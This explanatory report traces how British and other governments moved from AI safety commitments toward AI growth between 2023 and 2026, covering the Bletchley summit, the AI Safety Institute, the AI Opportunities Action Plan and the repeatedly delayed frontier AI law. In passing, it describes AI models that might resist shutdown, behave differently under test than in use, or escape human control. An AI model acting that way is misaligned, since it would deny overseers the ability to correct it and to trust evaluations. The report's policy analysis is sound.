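# How governments of different parties put AI growth ahead of AI safety

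## AI safety in government before 2025

Between 2024 and 2026, governments of the left, centre and right put the growth and adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of a safety agenda they had endorsed a year or two earlier. That agenda became public in November 2023 at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain's Conservative government hosted at Bletchley Park. Britain's governing party has since changed, and the European Union, Canada and Australia have loosened or dropped AI rules.

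Before 2025, British ministers spoke openly about humanity losing control of AI, and they funded a state body to test the most powerful models. They passed no law to address that risk or to support the testing.

### What governments meant by AI safety

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety very broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition covers both a biased recruitment tool and an engineered pandemic. The political argument was mostly about a narrower set of serious harms: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and systems escaping human control. The same document defined "AI security" much more narrowly than AI safety, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and disruption.

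The concern was about "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were chiefly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in enormous quantities of text and adjusts when it is wrong. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, curated datasets to steer its behaviour. At the time, a leading model cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, so only a handful of companies could afford one.

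A rival definition of frontier models was based on risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined them as highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It used "could" because nobody knows in advance which models are that dangerous. As a rough first marker, it suggested models trained with more computation than any before, perhaps 10^26 operations. The choice of definition matters for anyone drafting a law. A law that covers only the leading edge releases older models from scrutiny as newer ones overtake them, however dangerous the older ones are. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, pointed out that a risk-based definition would in time cover models far behind the state of the art,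 although the term "frontier" suggests the most advanced ones.

### Why testing before release became the central idea

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average performance will improve as they add data and computing power. They cannot predict which particular skills will appear. A company may therefore finish a model without knowing whether it can, say, guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, and the only way to find out is to test it. (Researchers dispute whether such skills really emerge suddenly, but the case for testing needs only that they surprise people.)

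The timing of the test matters because a regulator who discovers a dangerous ability cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several public websites.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues compared AI with food, drugs, airliners and cars, where safety rules already rely on tools for assessing new products. They proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do serious harm, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws. An alignment evaluation measures whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully or to resist being shut down. The developer would run its own tests, give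 outside researchers access, and submit to an independent audit. Bad results might delay a model's release or halt its training.

The proposal's supporters acknowledged its weaknesses. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task. Users keep finding abilities that developers missed, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. This is why most official texts of the period use the phrase "before and after release". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, records a different concern from critics outside this group, who objected that regulating frontier models would centralise power and direct attention to speculative security risks.

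Deciding what should happen when a model fails a safety test is harder than testing it. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was insufficient and wanted safety standards, duties on developers to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a risky training run might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator. In 2023, Britain adopted testing without a means of enforcement.

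### Britain under Rishi Sunak

Sunak, prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, began by prioritising growth. Under his government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route to challenge decisions. The principles would have no legal force at first, and there would be no new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that legislating too early would place undue burdens on business. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed the duty was unnecessary.

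Safety rose up the agenda within about three months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak and signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government already had a £100 million AI taskforce, originally set up to secure national capability and encourage wide adoption. In June Sunak announced the summit, and the government refocused the taskforce on safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI.

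The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that when Hogarth arrived, the responsible department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. The Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

Sunak gave his strongest warnings about AI a week before Bletchley. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He said that only the developers were testing their models, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Yet he also told people not to lose sleep over the extreme risks, called safe AI a way to attract jobs and investment, and said that Britain's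 answer was "not to rush to regulate" because, he argued, it made little sense to write laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found this inconsistent, since Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework but seemed content to let them go on doing it.

Rishi Sunak's government replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, so that AI companies would not be the only ones testing the safety of their own models. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and share information among governments, companies and researchers. The taskforce's work on AI adoption stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute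 could show that it still needed the money.

AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no responsibility for decisions about release. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. Its access to models depended on pledges that the leading companies had made to the taskforce and that the government hoped they would extend, and no law required companies to provide access. Remarks by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that the arrangement could work well. Ritchie and colleagues quote him describing giving the institute access to a model and watching it run large-scale tests at once.

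*The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) found the summit's declaration short of firm commitments. Three months later, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to consultation on the white paper, came closer than before to admitting that voluntary measures would not be enough in the long run. It acknowledged that general-purpose models fitted within no single regulator's remit and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and it concluded that every country would eventually need binding rules. But ministers would legislate only if they lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and if new duties would reduce those risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation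 and competition.

Before 2025, Britain had strong statements on AI safety, respectable institutions and almost no AI safety law. This position was also very recent. A later turn to growth looks like a retreat from the policy of November 2023, but more like a return to earlier policy if the comparison starts in March of that year.

### How Westminster and Brussels make law

In the British Parliament, ministers sit on the front bench of the governing party. The opposition's official spokespeople, or "shadow" ministers, sit opposite them. Everyone else is a backbencher, who can criticise but cannot commit the party to a policy. Press reports can obscure this distinction, since "Labour MPs demand AI law" may refer to a dozen backbenchers without their leader's support.

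The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. The King reads it, but ministers write it, and it lists the main bills they plan to introduce. Governments can add bills later, but a bill's absence from the speech is a good sign that it is a low priority. Members of either house who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so few of these bills become law against ministers' wishes, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to an issue.

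Three bodies make law in the European Union. The European Commission, its executive, proposes nearly all laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can each amend a proposal, and both must approve the same final text. Negotiators from all three usually settle that text in closed meetings called trilogues. Proposals to delay or cut back an existing law follow the same procedure. No single party is responsible for the result, because the commissioners, the national ministers and the parliamentary majority all come from several political families. The EU used this procedure to adopt a binding AI law, which Britain lacked. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and set extra requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models.

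### Three meanings of cross-party convergence

People who say that "all the parties agree" about AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A new government may keep its predecessor's policy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, yet Ritchie and colleagues judge that this was not a radical departure from Conservative policy. They also note that the new ministers commissioned advice on AI opportunities from Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for the Bletchley summit under Sunak. Such continuity is fairly easy to establish by comparing decisions before and after an election, but it does not prove that the parties share a conviction, because incoming ministers inherit the same officials and weak economy and deal with the same American companies.

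When the UK government published its consultation response in early 2024, PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that Matt Rodda, a Labour shadow minister, attacked the lack of a plan for legislation, and that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones said regulators had "no teeth". Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons technology committee, defended waiting until it was clear what law the country needed. The disagreement was limited to compulsion, and Rodda presented AI as fundamental to Labour's own mission of economic growth. An opposition may also agree with the government, but agreement is harder to demonstrate than disagreement, since a party that says nothing may approve, may not have noticed, or may have decided that the subject wins no votes.

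The remaining possibility is that governments of different party families move the same way in different countries. They did so at Bletchley, where they moved toward safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit's second day, recorded support for testing frontier models before and after deployment from a group that included Conservative Britain, a Democratic administration in Washington, Labor in Australia, the Liberals in Canada and Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition in Italy. Ten AI companies joined them. Some governments were more enthusiastic than others. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release with many tributes from abroad, Canada and Japan welcomed the institute, while the German government was "interestedly taking notice" of it and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate. If governments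 this varied could adopt safety as a goal together within a few months, it is not surprising that they could also abandon it together, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

### Words, institutions and law

A government can make safety less of a priority at any of three levels, and it may do so at one level but not another.

A government's language is the easiest thing to change and to misread. A prime minister opening a safety summit will talk about danger more than a finance minister launching an investment plan, so a fair comparison matches speeches with speeches and strategies with strategies. Safety counts as demoted here when later documents of the same type drop risks that earlier ones named, such as loss of control, or mention risk only as an obstacle to public trust and adoption. Praise for growth is not enough, because Sunak often praised growth while also promoting AI safety.

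Institutions can be judged by their money, access and powers. A safety institute is weakened if its budget shrinks, if companies stop showing it models before release, or if ministers redirect its staff to promoting AI. A new name is only a change in rhetoric unless the work changes too. A growing budget is not enough to show that an institute is strong, because the institute may still have no authority over the companies.

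Law gives the firmest evidence of whether a government has demoted AI safety, but what counts as demotion depends on the starting point. Where rules exist, as in the EU, it means repealing, narrowing or delaying them. Where a government has proposed rules, as in Canada and Australia, it means dropping the proposal. Britain had no frontier AI law to repeal, so the only possible demotion was failing to produce one that ministers had promised. That is less serious than repeal, and it barely applies to the Conservatives, whose conditions for legislating were so loose that they could always say the time had not come. Labour made a clearer promise before the 2024 election, so the lack of a bill is harder for it to explain.

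## Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour's first major AI policy document was about growth. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, commissioned it on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the general election, and published it on 13 January 2025. In a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), Kyle asked Matt Clifford to work out how government could speed up responsible AI adoption across the economy and help the AI industry grow and compete.

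Clifford's central argument for the plan is one an investor might make. He had organised Bletchley for Sunak and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research with public money. He also co-founded and chaired Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, according to Whittaker's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*.

In the second half of his statement, on frontier AI, Kyle said the government would legislate to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The same law would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, so that its remit no longer depended on ministers. He promised to consult on these proposals "shortly". Growth and frontier safety were separate work from the start, and Clifford was in charge only of growth.

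### What Clifford proposed

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has 50 recommendations in three parts. The first part has 30, on computing power, data, skills and regulation. The second has 19, on getting public services and businesses to use AI. The third has one, for a state unit to back British AI companies.

AI Growth Zones are areas where data centre developers get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. Clifford thought they could revive post-industrial towns, and he suggested Culham in Oxfordshire, headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a pilot. He also wanted at least a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies. He assumed in a footnote that each pound spent on AI chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would cost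 only roughly two and a half times as much at 2030 prices. Even after the expansion, he expected public machines to be the smallest part of the country's computing supply.

Clifford proposed an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" for public services. Officials would look for AI tools that might solve a known problem, test the promising ones quickly, and roll out the successful ones nationally. Clifford thought the public sector already had some good AI projects but that they were often small and isolated.

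Clifford's most interventionist idea was UK Sovereign AI, a unit that would invest in companies, form joint ventures, and offer frontier developers sites, data and help with recruitment. In return, Britain would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over the governance of frontier AI. Clifford doubted that the market alone would fund a new challenger to the leading firms, and he compared his approach to industrial policy in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

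### Where safety stands in the plan

The plan discusses safety in one subsection, 1.4, alongside regulation and assurance. Clifford began it by praising the "pro-innovation approach", the policy of Sunak's March 2023 white paper, as a strength that the government should be careful to preserve. He wrote that government must protect citizens from AI's most significant risks, but he did not name them. The plan does not mention loss of control or chemical or biological weapons, which Sunak had warned about a week before the Bletchley safety summit. Sunak was introducing that summit, however, while Clifford was writing a growth strategy, so the 2023 white paper is a closer comparison, and the plan seems to continue its approach.

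The subsection has eight recommendations, most of them about copyright, regulators' skills, and the market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether a system works as its maker claims. Only recommendation 23 deals directly with regulating frontier models. In it, Clifford asked the government to support and grow the AI Safety Institute and to "act quickly to provide clarity" on frontier regulation. He wanted any such rules to protect, as one of their main aims, the expertise and good working relationships that the institute had developed. That could mean giving the institute secure legal powers, or avoiding any law that would annoy the companies that were voluntarily letting it test their models.

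In Recommendation 28, Clifford wanted every regulator to publish each year how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in its sector, with figures such as the time it took to make licence decisions. He did not ask regulators to report any harm they had prevented. He suggested that if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, a central body with "higher risk tolerance" could license trials of AI products, even where a sector's own rules would not allow them. He proposed that this body take on the liability and start at small scale.

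### The "asymmetric bet"

Clifford admitted that nobody could say with certainty what AI would look like in a decade, but wrote that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He argued that if progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using today's systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continued, a country with a stake in advanced AI could help to shape it, while other countries would live with decisions made elsewhere. He called investment an "asymmetric bet" because he expected it to benefit Britain in both cases.

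In finance, an asymmetric bet is one where the investor can lose only a little but might win a lot, so Clifford's argument depends on the loss being limited. In the slow future, the loss is probably limited to the money, land and electricity Britain would have spent on data centres that nobody needed. Clifford did not estimate that loss, and his evidence for the gains is thin. His figure of £400 billion added to the economy by 2030 comes from a report on Google's impact in the UK. His claim that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time rests on interviews with business leaders.

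If AI advances quickly, the loss might have no obvious limit, because models could then escape human control or help people build weapons. Clifford left those harms out of the comparison. When he concluded that government must be prepared to "absorb some risk", he seems to have meant the risk of projects failing, rather than of systems hurting people.

Clifford only hinted at a decent reply to this, which is that Britain is a medium-sized country, and American and Chinese companies will build frontier models whether or not it builds data centres. Staying out would barely reduce the danger, and Britain would lose any say over what he called AI's "values, safety and governance". This argument seems right for supercomputers and scholarships. It is a much weaker defence of the central body in recommendation 28, because exempting products from sector rules can hurt people in Britain however fast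 AI advances elsewhere. The argument also assumes that a stake in AI brings influence, but Clifford offered no evidence for that, and Google DeepMind, his leading example of British success, belongs to an American company.

The same reasoning supports safety law. Narrow rules for a handful of frontier developers would do little harm if progress stalled, and might matter enormously if it continued. Such rules could put developers off Britain, whose light regulation Clifford counted as an advantage over other countries. But "underpreparing" surely includes failing to prepare for dangerous models, so his argument for hurrying applies to recommendation 23 as much as to the data centres.

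Clifford did not dismiss safety either. Kyle's terms for the plan did not mention regulation or the safety institute, but Clifford still asked for clarity on frontier models. He also listed Britain's leadership on AI safety among the "crucial prerequisites" without which his ambitions would not be credible. The following month, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Parliament more bluntly that none of the plan's benefits were possible unless the government could mitigate AI's risks. This is a good defence of Clifford, who wrote about opportunities because ministers had asked him to, but it only works for the government if ministers were working on the frontier law that Kyle had announced alongside the plan.

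### The government's response

Ministers published their formal response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on the same day. Kyle told MPs that they had accepted all 50 recommendations, which was a slight overstatement. The response marks 47 as "agree" and two, on a British media dataset for training AI and on visas for graduates, as "partially agree". For the remaining one, on changing copyright law to help AI developers mine text and data, ministers noted only that they had launched a consultation.

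Clifford's recommendation 28 would have required reports from all regulators, but ministers softened this to a "request" to regulators with significant AI activities. They did not adopt his proposal for a central body. Their list of what the Sovereign AI unit would do also omitted direct investment in companies, the first item in Clifford's offer to frontier firms.

On frontier safety, ministers went further than Clifford, who had asked for clarity. They promised to consult on legislation to protect citizens from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said they intended to make the safety institute a statutory body. They gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. The wording put kickstarting growth ahead of protecting citizens, but two days later Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, repeated the commitment to binding requirements in a written answer,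 *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm Bird & Bird, in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?*, found no sign of a change to Labour's pledge. Taken alone, the documents of January 2025 show that the government kept its legal commitment while putting more emphasis on growth.

### The Commons exchange

Kyle presented the plan to the House of Commons that afternoon. The parties argued mainly over which of them was better at promoting AI growth, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates.

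Alan Mak, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, thanked Clifford for his work but complained that the plan had been ready in September and due in November, and that it came with no new funding. He criticised Labour for cutting £1.3 billion the previous July from a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, both of which Clifford thought deserved support. He also objected to two new "quangos", or arm's-length public bodies, which he feared would burden companies with bureaucracy. Mak said the plan's omissions were "even more telling" than its contents, meaning that it did nothing to undo the damage from a rise in national insurance, a payroll tax. He mentioned safety only to claim credit for the Bletchley summit. His one demand about AI regulation was that Kyle rule out aligning it with the EU's.

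Kyle replied that the Conservatives had never allocated any money to the supercomputer and called the project a fraud on the scientific community. He did not answer the question about the EU.

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, came closest to criticising the plan on safety. She said innovation must come with safety and trust, and called for "the right guardrails". But she did not say the plan neglected safety, and her specific questions were about training, digital exclusion, copyright, safeguards for public data, and support for start-ups. Members of the Scottish National Party asked about copyright and a supercomputer for Edinburgh.

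No front bench accused the government of neglecting safety, and nobody on any bench asked about the promised law on frontier AI. The AI Safety Institute was mentioned by name once, when Labour's Warinder Juss asked what Kyle would do to make AI safe. Kyle praised its "world-class work" and then discussed data and algorithms.

This is fairly weak evidence that the parties agreed about safety. Ministers had promised in writing that same day to consult on frontier legislation, so the opposition had little reason to demand a consultation. The Conservatives did raise the law three days later in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (2025), Lord Markham, who opened for the party, welcomed Clifford's plan, asked for the AI bill's timeline and said it needed to be quick. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, repeated the pledge of binding requirements without giving a date.

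### One year on

Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, published a progress report on 29 January 2026. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), subtitled *One Year On*, ministers said that they had met 38 of the 50 actions. They had designated five AI Growth Zones, which they credited with £28.2 billion of investment, and had switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. An accompanying infographic from the UK government put AI computing capacity at 21 exaflops, up from 2 in 2024, with a target of 420 for 2030. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.)

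"Met" sometimes meant that officials had set something up. The trade body techUK noted particular progress on foundations such as planning for computing capacity, designating zones and creating institutions in *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Work was still under way to expand pilots nationally, help small businesses and resolve regulatory uncertainty.

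The Sovereign AI unit had grown more ambitious since the response, with up to £500 million and a plan to invest in companies after all. Asked about her main achievements at the start of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session in July, Kendall first named this fund and a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan. The unit had also begun working with frontier companies early on, and a February 2025 UK government press release credited it with a partnership with Anthropic, one of the developers that a frontier law would presumably cover. Clifford had suggested that Britain could influence frontier AI through both regulation and partnership, and ministers put their money and effort into partnership.

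The government did not provide the clarity it had promised on frontier regulation. Kyle had said "shortly", which the response changed to spring 2025. In June 2025, Vallance said he hoped to open a consultation before the end of the year (Hansard, 2025). On 3 December, Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session, as Hersey reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025), and the government turned to narrower problems such as protecting children online. *One Year On* covers the safety institute at length, including £240 million of funding and tests of 30 frontier models, but does not mention frontier legislation, a consultation or a statutory footing.

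Hersey, in *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* (2026), found the least progress in regulation, and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *AI report card update* (2026), calculated that the government had met only half of the recommendations on it. Both were mainly concerned with regulation that helps businesses adopt AI. Lewis Silkin regretted the lack of stronger AI legislation, but wrote that it had not been among the previous year's commitments. In its response to recommendation 23, the government had in fact committed to consulting on a frontier AI law.

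Ministers had meanwhile issued a call for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab". This would be a regulatory sandbox covering the whole economy, in which companies could try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. It would oversee responsible AI products "that current regulation hinders", much like the central body that Clifford had suggested in recommendation 28. A year after the plan, the government had sought views on relaxing existing rules for AI products, but not on its promised rules for frontier models.

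## Britain's postponed frontier AI law, 2024 to mid-2026

The frontier AI law that ministers had still not delivered by January 2026 began as one sentence in Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Computer Weekly, which quoted the passage, also reported that Labour planned a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and approve products faster.

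Labour had been more specific in opposition. After Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, called him "inaction man". The Independent wrote that Labour would force companies to report before they trained models above a certain capability level, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. Early in 2024 Kyle said that legislators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, he wanted a statutory duty to share test results with the government, in place of the voluntary agreement reached at Bletchley. The manifesto still promised binding rules but left out these details, so almost any legal duty on the relevant companies would have fulfilled it.

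### The King's Speech of July 2024

The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which set out Labour's first legislative programme, made a weaker commitment on AI than the party's manifesto. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In the sentence before, it said it "will legislate" on employment rights. The official text names planned bills in square brackets, but there is no bill named after the AI sentence.

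Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme contained more than 35 bills, but that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* found nothing about the law's content in either the speech or its briefing notes, and relied instead on what Kyle had said in February.

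Labour had been in office for less than two weeks, and some caution about a new field of law was reasonable. But the wording committed ministers only to seeking a law, which gave them a lot of discretion.

### What the first bill would have done

Kyle gave some details of the bill at a Financial Times conference that November. He said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element. Tech Monitor reported that the bill would turn those agreements into law and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, independent of Kyle's department. He expected to present it within the parliamentary session that had begun in July. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, gave the same two aims in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, based on media reports.

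The law would have required developers to hand over new models for testing, which had until then been voluntary. Moving the institute out of the department would also have made it harder for a minister to influence its findings.

In December 2024, Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law, and that he wanted broad legislation to avoid "over-regulation" (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The bill would have made testing mandatory without raising the standard of the tests, and Kyle did not describe it as a licensing system.

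Kyle's bill was modest compared with what British law lacked. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in November 2026. The missing measures included statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory reporting of incidents, and a power to stop a dangerous model. The bill would have closed the gap on access and left most of the others open. Such a narrow bill should have been fairly easy to draft, so complexity is not a good excuse for its failure to appear.

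### February 2025: waiting for Washington

Observers first expected a bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025, they expected it in the summer "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025).

Ministers did not announce this delay and kept promising the law in public. In January 2025 the government agreed with the Commons technology committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). On 3 February a written statement on AI and cyber-security, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), repeated the manifesto pledge almost word for word. It described a "highly targeted" law that would strengthen the institute and build on the safety commitments companies had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. A week later Patrick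 Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that the government remained committed to legislating and was "continuing to refine the proposals".

Later that month The Guardian cited unnamed Labour sources who said that ministers were delaying the bill to avoid diverging from Donald Trump's new administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* and Lewis Silkin both repeated the story, but they relied on The Guardian and so do not independently confirm it. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the technology committee, said on the record that her committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk. Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" at that month's AI summit in Paris. Onwurah's question reflected a suspicion and does not confirm the sources' account.

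The account is plausible, given the timing of Vance's speech and how much Britain wanted from American technology companies, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Kyle was already talking about legislating "next year" in November 2024, two months before Trump took office, so the bill had already slipped once by then. Vallance said publicly that ministers wanted an approach that was "future-proofed" against a fast-moving technology. Both reasons could be true, since a government worried about Washington's reaction would probably find more reasons to keep revising its proposals.

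### A bigger bill and a consultation that never came

The bill's focus began to change in spring 2025. On 29 April, Vallance told MPs that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and on superintelligence, which would exceed them. It would leave out anything that existing regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers would reserve the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected. The manifesto had been about companies "developing the most powerful AI models", and those companies and models already existed in 2024. Because nobody had yet built the systems that the law would now cover, ministers could delay it without obviously missing a deadline.

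In June the government delayed the bill again, by at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing The Guardian, reported that ministers now planned a broader bill, covering both safety and copyright, for the next parliamentary session. This time Kyle was quoted by name on the plan, but the timing came from unnamed sources, who said the next King's Speech might not come until May 2026, which turned out to be correct.

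Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass. The original version would have imposed a duty on a few developers that were mostly cooperating already. The copyright dispute was over whether AI companies may train models on books, music and pictures without permission. It set the technology industry against publishers and artists, and any answer was bound to anger one side. Ministers could have legislated for access to frontier models first, since that did not depend on settling how musicians should be paid, although a comprehensive bill might have been better law.

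An exchange in the Commons on 25 June shows that the government had little ready. Asked when it would bring forward proposals on AI, Chris Bryant, a technology minister, replied only that Parliament would see them once ministers had some, although Vallance had said in February that ministers were refining their proposals. The follow-up question was about licensing creative work, not dangerous models.

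The consultation would have been the first real test of the government's intentions, because officials would have had to state which companies they meant to cover and what those companies would have to do. Ministers missed two target dates and never published it, so neither supporters of a frontier law nor companies had an official text to respond to.

By the time Kendall played down the prospect of an AI bill in December 2025, ministers were looking to other legislation. They hoped to use the Online Safety Act, which governs internet platforms, to deal with AI harms, and an amendment to the crime and policing bill to deal with AI-generated child abuse material, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which drew on Politico's reporting. Both measures address serious harms that were already happening, but neither would give the institute a right to test frontier models.

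### The King's Speech of May 2026

The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, does not mention artificial intelligence, whereas the 2024 speech had included a weak sentence on it. The 2026 speech opens with "an increasingly dangerous and volatile world" and lists bills on state threats, cyber-security and energy independence. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) and *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, both call the absence of AI conspicuous.

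AI does come up in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), mainly under the Regulating for Growth Bill. This bill has two parts that matter here:

- A stronger "growth duty" would give a list of regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core functions. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" telling each regulator what growth means in its field, and regulators would face reporting requirements.
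- "Sandbox" powers would provide a legal basis for supervised trials like those proposed for the AI Growth Lab. If a trial worked, the government could quickly make the relaxed rules permanent. Ministers were exploring AI sandboxes that would cut across several sectors.

This was close to Clifford's recommendation 28. One part of that recommendation was reports on growth from regulators, which ministers had requested in January 2025 and would now require by law.

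Ministers wrote that the bill was "not about deregulation", and pointed to protections for consumers, workers and human rights during trials. That description fits a well-run sandbox, in which a regulator can watch a product closely before deciding whether a rule is obsolete. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, reported that critics worried about safeguards and about Parliament having less chance to scrutinise changes, while industry groups welcomed the powers but wanted clarity on wider AI regulation.

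In May 2026 ministers chose a sandbox without a frontier testing law. A government could pass both, letting a hospital try out a diagnostic tool while requiring the developer of the underlying model to submit it for testing.

### Was there a good case for waiting?

The government's main public argument was that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Vallance wrote in March 2025 that this was right for "most" systems, and in June he told a peer that "AI is not unregulated in the UK", since data protection, competition and equality law already applied. The approach has advantages, because a tool that reads scans and a tool that scores loan applications fail in different ways, and the medical and financial regulators understand those failures better than a new AI regulator would. The Tony Blair Institute said the approach was adaptable and grounded in context, but warned that many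 regulators lacked the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out.

But this argument does not apply to the promised law. Labour had proposed to regulate only the few models whose dangers arise before anybody puts them to a particular use. No sector regulator oversees somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, as one would oversee a hospital or a bank. Vallance himself allowed for exceptions when he said "most" and, in his June answer, "vast majority". Ritchie and colleagues describe British policy as governing AI at the point of use while avoiding direct regulation of the technology. The manifesto pledge was meant to introduce some direct regulation.

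Ministers had a stronger argument when they said that a law might quickly become outdated. A statute that defined frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power could easily miss a dangerous model trained with less. The first bill was less vulnerable to this problem than most, because a duty to hand over models need not specify the tests, and the institute could change those as it learned. But waiting also had a drawback, because AI kept improving. In 2024, the best systems could just about search the web on their own. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an appeal to Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, Ritchie admitted that the case for the pledge in 2024 had "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities", but argued that those capabilities had since arrived.

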